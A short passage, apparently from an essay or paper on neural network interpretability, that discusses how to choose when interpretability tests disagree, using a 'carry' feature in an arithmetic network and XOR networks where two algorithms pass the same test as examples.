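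People who hold this view still have to decide what to do when the tests disagree. For the carry, the answer depends on the aim of the explanation, because the feature is useful for changing the network's sums but poorly explains how the network computes them. The XOR networks are a harder case because two algorithms pass the same test equally well, and nobody has proposed a second test for choosing between them.
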